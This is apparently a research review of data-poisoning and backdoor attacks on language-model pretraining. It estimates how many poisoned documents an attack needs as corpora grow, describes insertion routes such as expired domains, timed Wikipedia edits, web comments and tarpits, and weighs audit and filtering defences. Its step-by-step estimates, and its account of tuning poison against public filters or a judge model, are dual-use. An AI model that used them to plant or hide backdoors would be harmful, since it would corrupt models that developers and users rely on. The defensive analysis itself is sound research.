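At a fixed model size, this is a threshold in share, so g = 1. But if the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of exposures needed is f × D, which scales as D^(1 − 1.152), or D^(−0.15). A tenfold increase in both would reduce the count by about 30%. So a harm that depends entirely on share at a fixed model size could appear to require a nearly constant count in an experiment that follows the Chinchilla ratio. However, the exponent comes from small models and facts in a uniform format, and the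 theory assumes the model has trained long enough to use its capacity optimally.

The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, not on how much text the dataset contributes. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 40%, counting the discarded people as failures. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero.

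### Why a backdoor might fade more slowly

Larger models learn more from each exposure, which is the best-supported explanation for why dilution disappears when model and corpus grow together. Bordt and colleagues, Chang and colleagues and *Hubble* all found this effect in language models. In a related result, *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) found that altering the training objective to encourage memorization raised recall of planted questions about twice as much in its largest model as in its smallest. But model size can't explain why gibberish resists dilution when the size is fixed.

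An obvious difference is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely teaches the model to respond to the trigger normally. This is why unrelated text didn't change the trigger's weight in the regression account of contrasting examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier if the attacker can make the example strong enough.

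For language models, the idea that threats are diluted when other data contradicts them is still a hypothesis, and contradiction alone doesn't explain the results. *Hubble* models remembered invented biographies less well in the larger corpus, even though no web page contradicts the birthday of a person who doesn't exist. A weaker version of the hypothesis might hold, in which learning the many other birthdays that appear in similar sentences on the web could disturb the memory of an invented one. Little web text resembles a random trigger string, so its memory would be disturbed less.

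Another hypothesis is that models retain a short rule shared by varied examples better than an exact passage. The 250 poisoned documents differ in their ordinary text and random tokens, and share only a short rule. To recite a passage, a model has to get every token right, so a small loss anywhere breaks the recitation. Paraphrased facts faded more slowly, which gives the hypothesis some support, though the difference was small.

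Limited capacity could also affect backdoor rules and biographical facts differently. Morris and colleagues measured a limit on how much a model can store, but a rule such as "write gibberish after this string" takes up almost none of it. Learning the rule also improves prediction more than learning a birthday does. Each poisoned document contains hundreds of random tokens that a model would predict very badly if it continued with fluent text, whereas a birthday improves only a few predictions. Under the theory of Gu and colleagues, the rule would then be worth storing at a far smaller share of the training data than a biographical fact.

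If so, the gibberish runs were all above the threshold, where the number of poisoned documents determines whether the attack works. A long enough run would fall below it, and the number of documents needed would then rise suddenly. Nobody has calculated where that point lies, and doing so would be difficult because a model can also recognize gibberish from the first few random tokens without any rule, so the rule helps it less.

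Finally, the two lines of research measure success differently. The gibberish backdoors ended far above the threshold for success, so an association could weaken considerably and still pass. Memorization researchers often use loss or membership inference, which are sensitive to small changes, but once these measures reach their ceilings, they no longer show dilution either. *Hubble* passages with 256 copies, about as many as the poisoned documents, were almost perfectly detectable even in the corpus of 500 billion tokens. The choice of measure probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of results, but not the sparsest backdoor run, where the toy model predicts outright failure.

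These explanations make different predictions, so experiments at a fixed model size could separate them.

| Explanation | Standing | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models learn more per exposure | Well supported, but irrelevant at a fixed model size | Vary model size and corpus size independently |
| Clean text never contradicts the trigger | Hypothesis, insufficient alone | Add clean documents that contain the trigger followed by normal text, and see whether the backdoor starts to dilute |
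| Many documents share one rule | Hypothesis | Plant the same short association in varied documents and in identical copies |
| Capacity goes to what reduces error most | Supported for facts, hypothesis for backdoors | Lengthen training until the count needed rises suddenly, then check whether a larger model delays the rise |
| Backdoor tests have an easier threshold | Probably part of the answer | Score backdoors and passages by the change in log probability of the planted text |

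One set of runs could cover most of this. Researchers could train a model of about 1 billion parameters on 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and plant gibberish rules, invented facts and random passages in the same corpora with the same numbers of exposures. Stopping the exposures halfway in some runs would let them measure k directly for each kind of text. The longest run would need a trillion tokens, twice as many as the largest *Hubble* runs, but the first useful result would come at 100 tokens per parameter. The toy model with the OLMo rate predicts that 250 exposures have less than a quarter of the strength there that they have at 20 tokens per parameter. If a backdoor hadn't weakened by then, it would have to be fading more slowly than memorized text.

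## How many harmful documents reach the training set

Poisoning experiments start with the harmful text already in the corpus, but a real attacker has to get it there. The number of harmful documents that arrive can grow with the corpus even if the number needed for the attack to work doesn't. For the gibberish backdoor, g is probably between 0 and 0.2, so the threat grows even if h, the exponent for the supply of harmful documents, is only slightly higher than g.

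The supply of harmful documents tends to grow with the corpus because a bigger corpus draws on more websites, and outsiders can write to many of them. How fast it grows depends on where the extra text comes from. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 pages on the open web and a developer's filters let in 10% of them. If the developer doubles the corpus by buying newspaper archives, the number of the attacker's pages that get in stays at 100. If the developer instead keeps twice as much of the same crawl, about 200 get in, so the supply grows in proportion to the corpus (h = 1) even though the attacker wrote nothing new. That growth stops (h = 0) only once the corpus contains all 1,000 pages.

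Some sites generate pages endlessly, so the amount of text they contribute depends mainly on how many pages per site the crawler's operator allows. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a tarpit, a program that generates such a site to trap crawlers. Their crawler exhausted an ordinary site of similar design after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when it reached the researchers' cap of 1,500 requests.

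### Expired domains and timed edits

Early poisoning research mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get text or images into a published dataset.

One attack relies on expired domains. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it controls the images those users download from it. In the ten datasets studied, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and the share was generally higher in older datasets. Buying control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, would have cost $60.

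Their estimates also show how the amount of data an attacker could supply changes with dataset size. The last column below multiplies each dataset's size by the share that $1,000 could buy.

| Dataset | Images | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
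| COYO-700M | 747 million | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |

The largest dataset is about 700 times the size of the smallest, and the same budget buys about 90 times as many images in it, which makes h roughly 0.7. The estimate is crude because the shares are rounded lower bounds and the datasets differ in age.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the domains, returned only error messages, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

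The other route is Wikipedia, which matters more for language models. Wikipedia discourages crawling and publishes periodic snapshots instead. In 2023 it copied articles into these snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a bad edit to land just before an article was copied. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if editors reverted it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

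After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. The check protects against altered images, but it also rejects many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

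Hashes can't protect a text corpus built from a general web crawl. A matching hash shows only that a page hasn't changed since it was indexed, and a poisoned page may already have been harmful then. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to spot bad changes.

### From a web comment to a training document

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues therefore studied a route that reaches far more of the web, the comment sections on ordinary pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the inclusion probability as a product of three stages:

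P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The second and third probabilities apply only to text that passed the earlier stages. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the public tools used for Dolma 3.

Of 181,857 pages sampled from a Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filtering was much harsher. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% overall. The inclusion probability is then

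0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor, would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

Only about 6,500 of the total 190,000 pages have any comments, and an attempt on the rest takes almost no effort. However, many comment sections require an account. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments had a form open to anyone. If the other 77% are out of reach, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03% and the total rises above 800,000 pages. The researchers also warn that sites may have defences against automated posting that aren't visible in an archived page.

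A page with a planted comment also contains much less poisoned text than a document from the backdoor experiments. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would plant the same backdoor.

Whether a page survived filtering depended mostly on the rest of the page, not the comment. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Survival didn't improve significantly when a language model revised the planted text over several rounds using feedback from the filters. Most of the protection therefore comes from developers discarding most of the web, so it weakens if they discard less.

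Attackers can't get text into the training set through advertisements, even though advertisers can also put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the code, most of the slots filled, but usually inside separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms or from stray code, so an attacker couldn't have chosen it.

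### How the recipe changes the supply

The 0.13% inclusion probability applies to one pipeline, and others give very different results. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through three published recipes for cleaning web data, named after the datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. Poison Fountain is a service that supplies crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors, and Nepenthes is a tarpit that generates rambling prose. The table shows the percentage of documents that survived.

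| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, modelled on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Stricter filtering can greatly reduce the amount of harmful text, but these filters don't check for errors. They removed Poison Fountain text mainly because it looked like technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters removed real documentation even more often than Poison Fountain text.

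Judging by these numbers, h can also exceed 1. A developer who switched from FineWeb's filters to C4's would keep 1.8 times as many pages of the raw crawl but 3.9 times as many Poison Fountain texts, which corresponds to an h of about 2.4. The same switch would let in fewer Nepenthes pages. So a developer who relaxes filters to get more data can't assume that the harmful share stays constant.

Training on the same documents several times reduces the number that an attacker has to get into the training set. Olmo 3's best web text received seven passes, so 36 harmful documents in it would give about 250 exposures. At the HalfLife rate, getting 36 documents in would take about 27,000 attempts, compared with 190,000 for 250 separate documents. This is close to a worst case, since few pages with comments would earn the highest rating, and repeating one document may teach a model less than the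 same number of different ones. But a high rating doesn't mean that a page is accurate, and DCLM's quality classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

Licensed text should help the defender. An outsider can't easily add an article to a publisher's archive, so buying the archive increases D and lowers the poison share without changing the poison count. This helps mainly against general damage, and it helps less if the licensed material comes from a forum where anyone can post.

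Some developers create synthetic data by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. How often poison survives the rewriting depends on its type. Graf and colleagues tested this on roughly 300 documents for each of four attacks. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, word-for-word repetition of an instruction in 1.0%, a rare trigger string in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%.

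Rewriting could therefore stop most gibberish backdoors but let through most false beliefs. It can even multiply planted claims, which appear 2.3 times each on average if a developer trains on the original page and two rewritten versions. The prose documents that planted Hu and colleagues' command backdoor might also survive rewriting well, but this experiment didn't include anything like them.

Crawler blocking could raise the share of poisoned documents in the training set. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues. They also cite a finding that over 28% of the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, a web-text dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, attributes the trend partly to fear of losing advertising and licensing revenue.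 Someone who wants to poison a model has no reason to block crawlers. If blocking removed 28% of the clean text and no poisoned text, the poisoned share would rise by about 39%, though the number of poisoned documents would stay the same. The training set would also contain fewer true documents to counter false claims on the same subject.

### Attempts to corrupt models in 2026

By 2026, people were openly trying to poison web-scale training data. Poison Fountain launched in January with a statement that its makers "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Website owners can redirect crawlers to its feed, which generates new text or code for every request.

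Poison Fountain's material is advertised as faulty, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of the 322 documents they checked by hand. A standard pipeline for cleaning code accepted 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. That pipeline takes its data from public repositories, so the code would have to get into one first. A separate tool automates the uploading, but the researchers didn't measure how much code has entered training sets that way.

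The researchers measured how much tool output reached Common Crawl. Its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. All three sites belong to the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers identified didn't appear in Common Crawl. They found another 4,353 documents on two sites run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, but left them out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites.

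A page captured by Common Crawl may not reach a training set. The researchers searched part of the released FineWeb dataset, covering more than 443 million documents from two of the 2025 crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze, and one of them was in FineWeb. This matches the 3.0% survival rate they measured for archived Nepenthes pages, which is some evidence that such estimates work in practice.

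Nobody trained a model on this material, so its effect is unknown, but it is probably negligible at the volumes found. The Poison Fountain documents have no common trigger or claim, so they should behave like general damage, and they make up only one page in 443 million. But the operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect, and they may have stored much more of this material.

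Other groups write the false text themselves. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced the error partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group had 46,000 followers by August, and Reddit had taken no action because it considered the posts satire. The false posts were days or weeks old, and the search tool drew on web sources when it answered. The incident shows that planted text can mislead a search tool, but not that it changed a trained model.

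Most of the evidence about state propaganda has the same limitation. In early 2025 the monitoring organisation NewsGuard reported that a Russian network called Pravda was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives for language models to use (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. Russian-language answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Latvian ones. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and the rate didn't rise before the election. The paper attributes the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

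The risk looks greater for subjects that few others write about. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked two models about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The report describes this as a search problem, in which a model retrieves the only pages available. Those pages could still enter later training sets, where just as few true documents would counter them. To find out whether the pages have changed a model, researchers would need to turn search off and compare versions trained before and after the pages appeared, ideally on claims that exist nowhere else.

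## Auditing a corpus when the harmful share shrinks

About 250 documents can plant a gibberish backdoor in a model. Ettinger and colleagues drew Olmo 3's training text from a pool of almost 10 billion documents, so anyone auditing that pool for such an attack would be looking for about one document in every 40 million. In a corpus ten times as large, the same 250 documents would be one in 400 million, and the attack might work just as well.

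### Reading a random sample

Suppose a corpus holds N documents, k of them harmful, and an auditor reads m documents at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of finding at least one harmful document is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − k/N)^m

Setting this to 95% and solving for m gives

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − k/N) ≈ 3N/k

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x when x is tiny. With 250 harmful documents among 10 billion, m is about 120 million, or 1.2% of the corpus. At a minute per document, that would take one person about 1,000 years of full-time work. The likely reward is a handful of the 250 documents at most, and only if the reader recognizes them.

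If harmful text made up a constant share k/N of the corpus, the required sample size m would also stay constant. At a share of 0.1%, reading 3,000 documents is enough in a corpus of any size. If the number of harmful documents is constant instead, the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus. A sample of fixed size can therefore still estimate general quality as the corpus grows, but it becomes less likely to find backdoors.

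An audit that finds no harmful documents in a random sample only sets an upper limit on the harmful share. An auditor who reads a million randomly chosen documents and finds nothing harmful can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million are harmful. A corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain nearly 30,000 harmful ones.

### False alarms

Software can check every document, which solves the sampling problem but creates false alarms. A filter's recall, r, is the fraction of harmful documents it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the fraction of clean documents it flags by mistake. For a filter with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%,

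harmful documents flagged = r × k = 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248

clean documents flagged = f × (N − k) ≈ 0.001 × 10 billion = 10 million

So about one flagged document in 40,000 is harmful. If the corpus grows tenfold and the attacker adds nothing, it is one in 400,000.

Real filters can have much higher false-positive rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal training data that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 test corpora and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean examples. The best competing filter caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%. On 10 billion documents, *TraceGuard*'s rates would mean flagging 540 million clean documents to catch 246 harmful ones.

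How much false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with flagged documents. Deleting 10 million of them removes only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than ordinary quality filters remove, but reviewing that many by hand is impractical. False alarms are therefore a bigger obstacle to finding out whether and how somebody attacked the corpus than to removing the poison.

*DETER* (2026) shows how much other text a filter can remove when it favours recall. Its filter, designed to keep medical text out of pretraining, removed 99% of medical documents in a test, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. When applied to the corpus, it discarded a fifth of all tokens. A threshold that balanced false positives and false negatives would have left 15% of the medical documents in place. A developer might accept losing a fifth of the corpus to filter a single topic, but five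 independent filters of this kind would leave only a third of the text.

### How much recall is enough

A filter doesn't have to catch everything. If K_in harmful documents reach it and an attack needs K_need, the filter stops the attack when

(1 − r) × K_in < K_need

or equivalently r > 1 − K_need/K_in. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in this condition. In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were never enough for the gibberish backdoor, so leaving at most 100 is a reasonable target for that attack.

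| Harmful documents that reach the filter | Recall needed to leave 100 | False alarms among 10 billion documents | False alarms among 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 2,500 | 96% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 10 million | 100 million |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because attacks use so little poison. That is true when an attacker supplies many times more documents than the attack needs, but a mediocre filter could stop one who supplies barely enough. Corpus growth affects the required recall indirectly, by changing the supply of harmful documents or the number needed. If the supply grows with corpus size D as D^h and the number needed grows as D^g, the fraction a filter can miss while still stopping the attack changes as D^(g − h). If supply grows in proportion to the corpus and the number needed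 stays constant (h = 1, g = 0), a corpus ten times as large reduces that fraction to a tenth.

A filter with 99% recall forces an attacker to make 100 times as many attempts. Based on the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated, planting 250 documents through web comments would take about 19 million attempts instead of 190,000.

This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. Many filters are public, so an attacker can test drafts against them and keep only the ones that pass. The filter's recall on that attack is then close to zero, whatever its average recall. Developers also can't measure recall on poison that nobody has found. They could plant harmless test documents and count how many the filter flags, but the result would apply only to poison that resembles those documents.

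### Copies and unusual strings

The main ways of searching a corpus differ in what they can find and in how their cost grows.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication and clustering | Copies and near-copies | The same message in varied documents | Slightly faster than the number of documents |
| Search for unusual strings | Known strings and odd vocabulary | Triggers made of ordinary words | One index of the corpus, then very slowly per search |
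| Quality classifiers | Badly formatted or incoherent pages | Fluent text that is wrong | With the number of documents |
| Screening by a language model | Kinds of poison someone can describe | Poison with no visible sign in any one document | With documents and the size of the screening model |
| Tracing outputs | Text that the model repeats word for word | Paraphrases, and backdoors nobody has triggered | One index, then very slowly per search |
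| Influence estimates | Documents that push the model towards an output | Backdoors nobody has triggered | With documents and model size |

Deduplication is the cheapest of these for its reach. Comparing every pair of documents would be impossible, so software compares short fingerprints. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words and measures similarity, J, as the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. A method called MinHash turns each document into a list of numbers, each of which matches the corresponding number for another document with probability J. The software then splits the list into B groups of R numbers and treats two documents as near-copies if any whole group matches, which happens with probability

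P = 1 − (1 − J^R)^B

With 16 groups of 8 numbers, for example, the software catches 99.99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 6% of those at 0.5, and almost none at 0.2.

This steep drop works well for removing copied pages. Ettinger and colleagues cut their web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion with exact matching, then to 9.8 billion with near-duplicate removal. Deduplication would reduce a page posted on thousands of sites to a single document. But the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues share little except the trigger, so their similarity is close to zero. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication had no effect on whether their planted comments survived, because each was on a different page.

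Deduplication works better against some sabotage tools than others. Zhang and colleagues found that it removed most of what Common Crawl had captured from a home-made tarpit, because the tarpit reused a small pool of pages. It removed only 16 of 525 captures from the Nepenthes maze and Poison Fountain. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so a list of known bad pages wouldn't catch its next one.

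Deduplication now takes much less memory. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that compares each new batch of data with everything already collected. It stores 128 bytes per document on disk and built an index for a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the fingerprints. A standard in-memory version needed about 6.5 kilobytes per document and ran out of its 900 gigabytes of memory after 174 million documents. For 10 billion documents, the new system would need 1.3 terabytes of disk, while the standard version would need 65 terabytes of memory.

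Searching for exact text also scales well when the auditor knows what to look for. To find test questions, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in an evaluation example. Auditors have no similar list of text to search for when looking for poison. They can't identify a trigger that appears in 250 documents by its rarity alone, because the names of most people and products are also rare. The trigger may also look ordinary, as did Hu and colleagues' more effective one, which was a family of common file paths.

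Anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of the corpus, do badly for the same reason. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports tests of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poison designed to extract other people's fine-tuning data. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best one caught 38.8% of it, but 63% of what it flagged was clean.

### Classifiers and language models as filters

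Zhang and colleagues found that quality classifiers, which already score every page in many pipelines, hardly distinguish poison from clean text of the same kind. They took three published attacks with known effects on models, paired each poisoned document with its clean original, and ran both through the classifiers. Acceptance rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in one case the poisoned version passed more often.

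The filters mostly respond to form. When the researchers rebuilt the home-made tarpit's pages with random prose, 91.9% passed the FineWeb recipe, and changing one feature of the formatting could cut that to almost nothing. Poison Fountain text was also more predictable to a language model than FineWeb's own pages, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42. Filtering barely changed the share of Poison Fountain code files with defects, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% among the files that survived. Checking whether the code imports real libraries wouldn't help much either, because its imports failed less often than those in a standard code dataset (3.0% compared with 10.0%).

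A language model can classify documents by meaning as well as form, but this takes more compute. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 23.6 billion documents by topic, type and quality. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 GPUs. At that rate, 10 billion documents would take about 38,000 GPU-hours, which a large developer can easily supply. The model was trained on labels from one with 32 billion parameters, and running that larger model on every document would take roughly 64 times as much compute.

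The labels covered technical correctness but not poisoning, and it is unclear how well a model could label poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain documents. The models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

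The strongest evidence against filtering comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted any answer that referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked for their favourites, these models often named the target, which models trained on clean answers almost never did. The effect carried over between model families, unlike the effect in earlier subliminal learning experiments with number lists.

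The researchers first tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on a standard backdoor with a fixed trigger word, and both caught every poisoned example. On the new poison, the word-frequency filter flagged 4.1 to 5.4%, about the rate at which it was set to flag clean text. The judge flagged 0.1 to 1.2%, and still only 1.4 to 5.8% when given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked.

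This failure is partly due to the experiment's design. While creating the poison, Draganov and colleagues discarded every example in which the same judge model detected any affection for the target, so the judge was bound to find little in what remained. But a real attacker could do the same. The paper also understates the benefit of paraphrasing by calling it marginal. When another model rewrote every answer, GPT-4.1 mini named the target less than half as often for three of the four targets, but more often for the UK.

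Corpus growth may help against this attack, because Draganov and colleagues found that its effectiveness depends on the share of poison. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixes were 40% poison. If that pattern holds more widely, g is about 1, and this poison is the easiest to dilute even though it is the hardest to filter. But they tested only small fine-tuning sets, and their main datasets consisted entirely of poison. A developer who buys a whole dataset from one supplier gets no dilution from documents elsewhere in the pretraining corpus.

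### Working back from a bad output

An auditor who has already seen a model misbehave can search for the cause, which avoids the many false alarms. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

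The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so a search can halve the remaining range at each step. Searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. A corpus ten times as large adds only three or four steps, but the index grows in proportion to the corpus.

Searching the corpus for the model's harmful output would work well on the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues, because the command contains a web address that the attacker controls. A search for that address would find the poisoned documents. The method wouldn't work on gibberish, because a model produces new random text each time, or on a false claim that the model restates in its own words. For code, renaming variables is enough to defeat it. The tool in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) ranked the true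 source of renamed code far lower than a competing method did once the snippet was longer than 15 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the output. Influence estimates try to measure the cause directly. The classic formula scores the effect of a training document z on an output q as

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which training on a text would move the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained model. The score is high if training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also makes q more likely. Unlike a word search, this could connect a false belief to articles that express it in different words.

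The calculation requires a gradient for every document, and computing those with the full model takes about as much work as training on the corpus once. Storing them is also a problem. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a compressed version that keeps 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024. At two bytes per number, that reduces the storage for 10 billion documents from 20 terabytes per layer to 1.3.

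Influence tracing has scaled faster to larger models than to larger corpora. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) covered models of up to 8 billion parameters and corpora of up to 160 billion tokens. It found that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer often weren't those that stated the fact, though the two sets aligned more closely in larger models. *LoRIF* (2026) extended the approach to a 70-billion-parameter model, but its large tests traced fine-tuning data and it left full pretraining corpora for future work.

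Both kinds of tracing need a bad output to start from. A backdoor that nobody has triggered gives the auditor nothing to trace.

### Checking sources instead of documents

Provenance records let a developer concentrate on text that outsiders could have written. If 3.4% of the documents in a 10-billion-document corpus have comments, as in the crawl that Graf and colleagues sampled, and an attacker can reach only those pages, the auditor has 340 million documents to check. The random sample shrinks from 120 million documents to about 4 million, and the filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 340,000 false alarms instead of 10 million. About one in 1,400 flagged documents would be harmful. The auditor would still have a lot to read, and would miss harmful documents that the attacker inserted another way, such as by buying an expired domain.

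Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to use such information, though they haven't tested them. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as suspect, but this would flag every active discussion and miss text that was already in the first snapshot.

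Capping how much each site can contribute works against an attacker who controls few sites. The Nepenthes maze put 495 distinct documents into Common Crawl in six months, and a cap of 10 pages per site would have cut that to 10. But a cap of 50 would still let an attacker with five sites place 250 documents, and a cap doesn't stop comments scattered across thousands of unrelated sites. Large sites such as Wikipedia would need exceptions, which would make them more attractive targets.

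A publisher's digital signature adds to the protection that hashes give by confirming who released a snapshot. A developer who checks both the signature and the hashes would notice if someone had altered the files in storage. But neither protects against a page that was already harmful when the crawler fetched it.

Records are also useful after an attack, because a developer who discovers a bad source needs to remove it. Removal is harder once deduplication has merged sources. Suppose datasets A and B contain the same page, and the software keeps A's copy. If the developer later withdraws A, the index still has to show that B contained the page. Yang and colleagues tag their index by dataset and keep the fingerprints of documents they removed as duplicates of earlier data, so they can withdraw a dataset without rebuilding the whole index.

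Zyphra has used its provenance-tagging system on more than 30 billion documents, so keeping such records is practical at this scale. But the tags identify datasets, not individual authors or pages, and withdrawing a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it.

### Standards and legal duties

Outside developers' own systems, records of where datasets came from and how they are licensed are often poor. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in an audit first published in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for around 70% of them, and that many of the licences they did list were wrong. The audit helps developers avoid datasets with unclear origins or legal problems, but it doesn't check individual documents for poison, and a dataset with complete and accurate records can still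 contain 250 poisoned pages.

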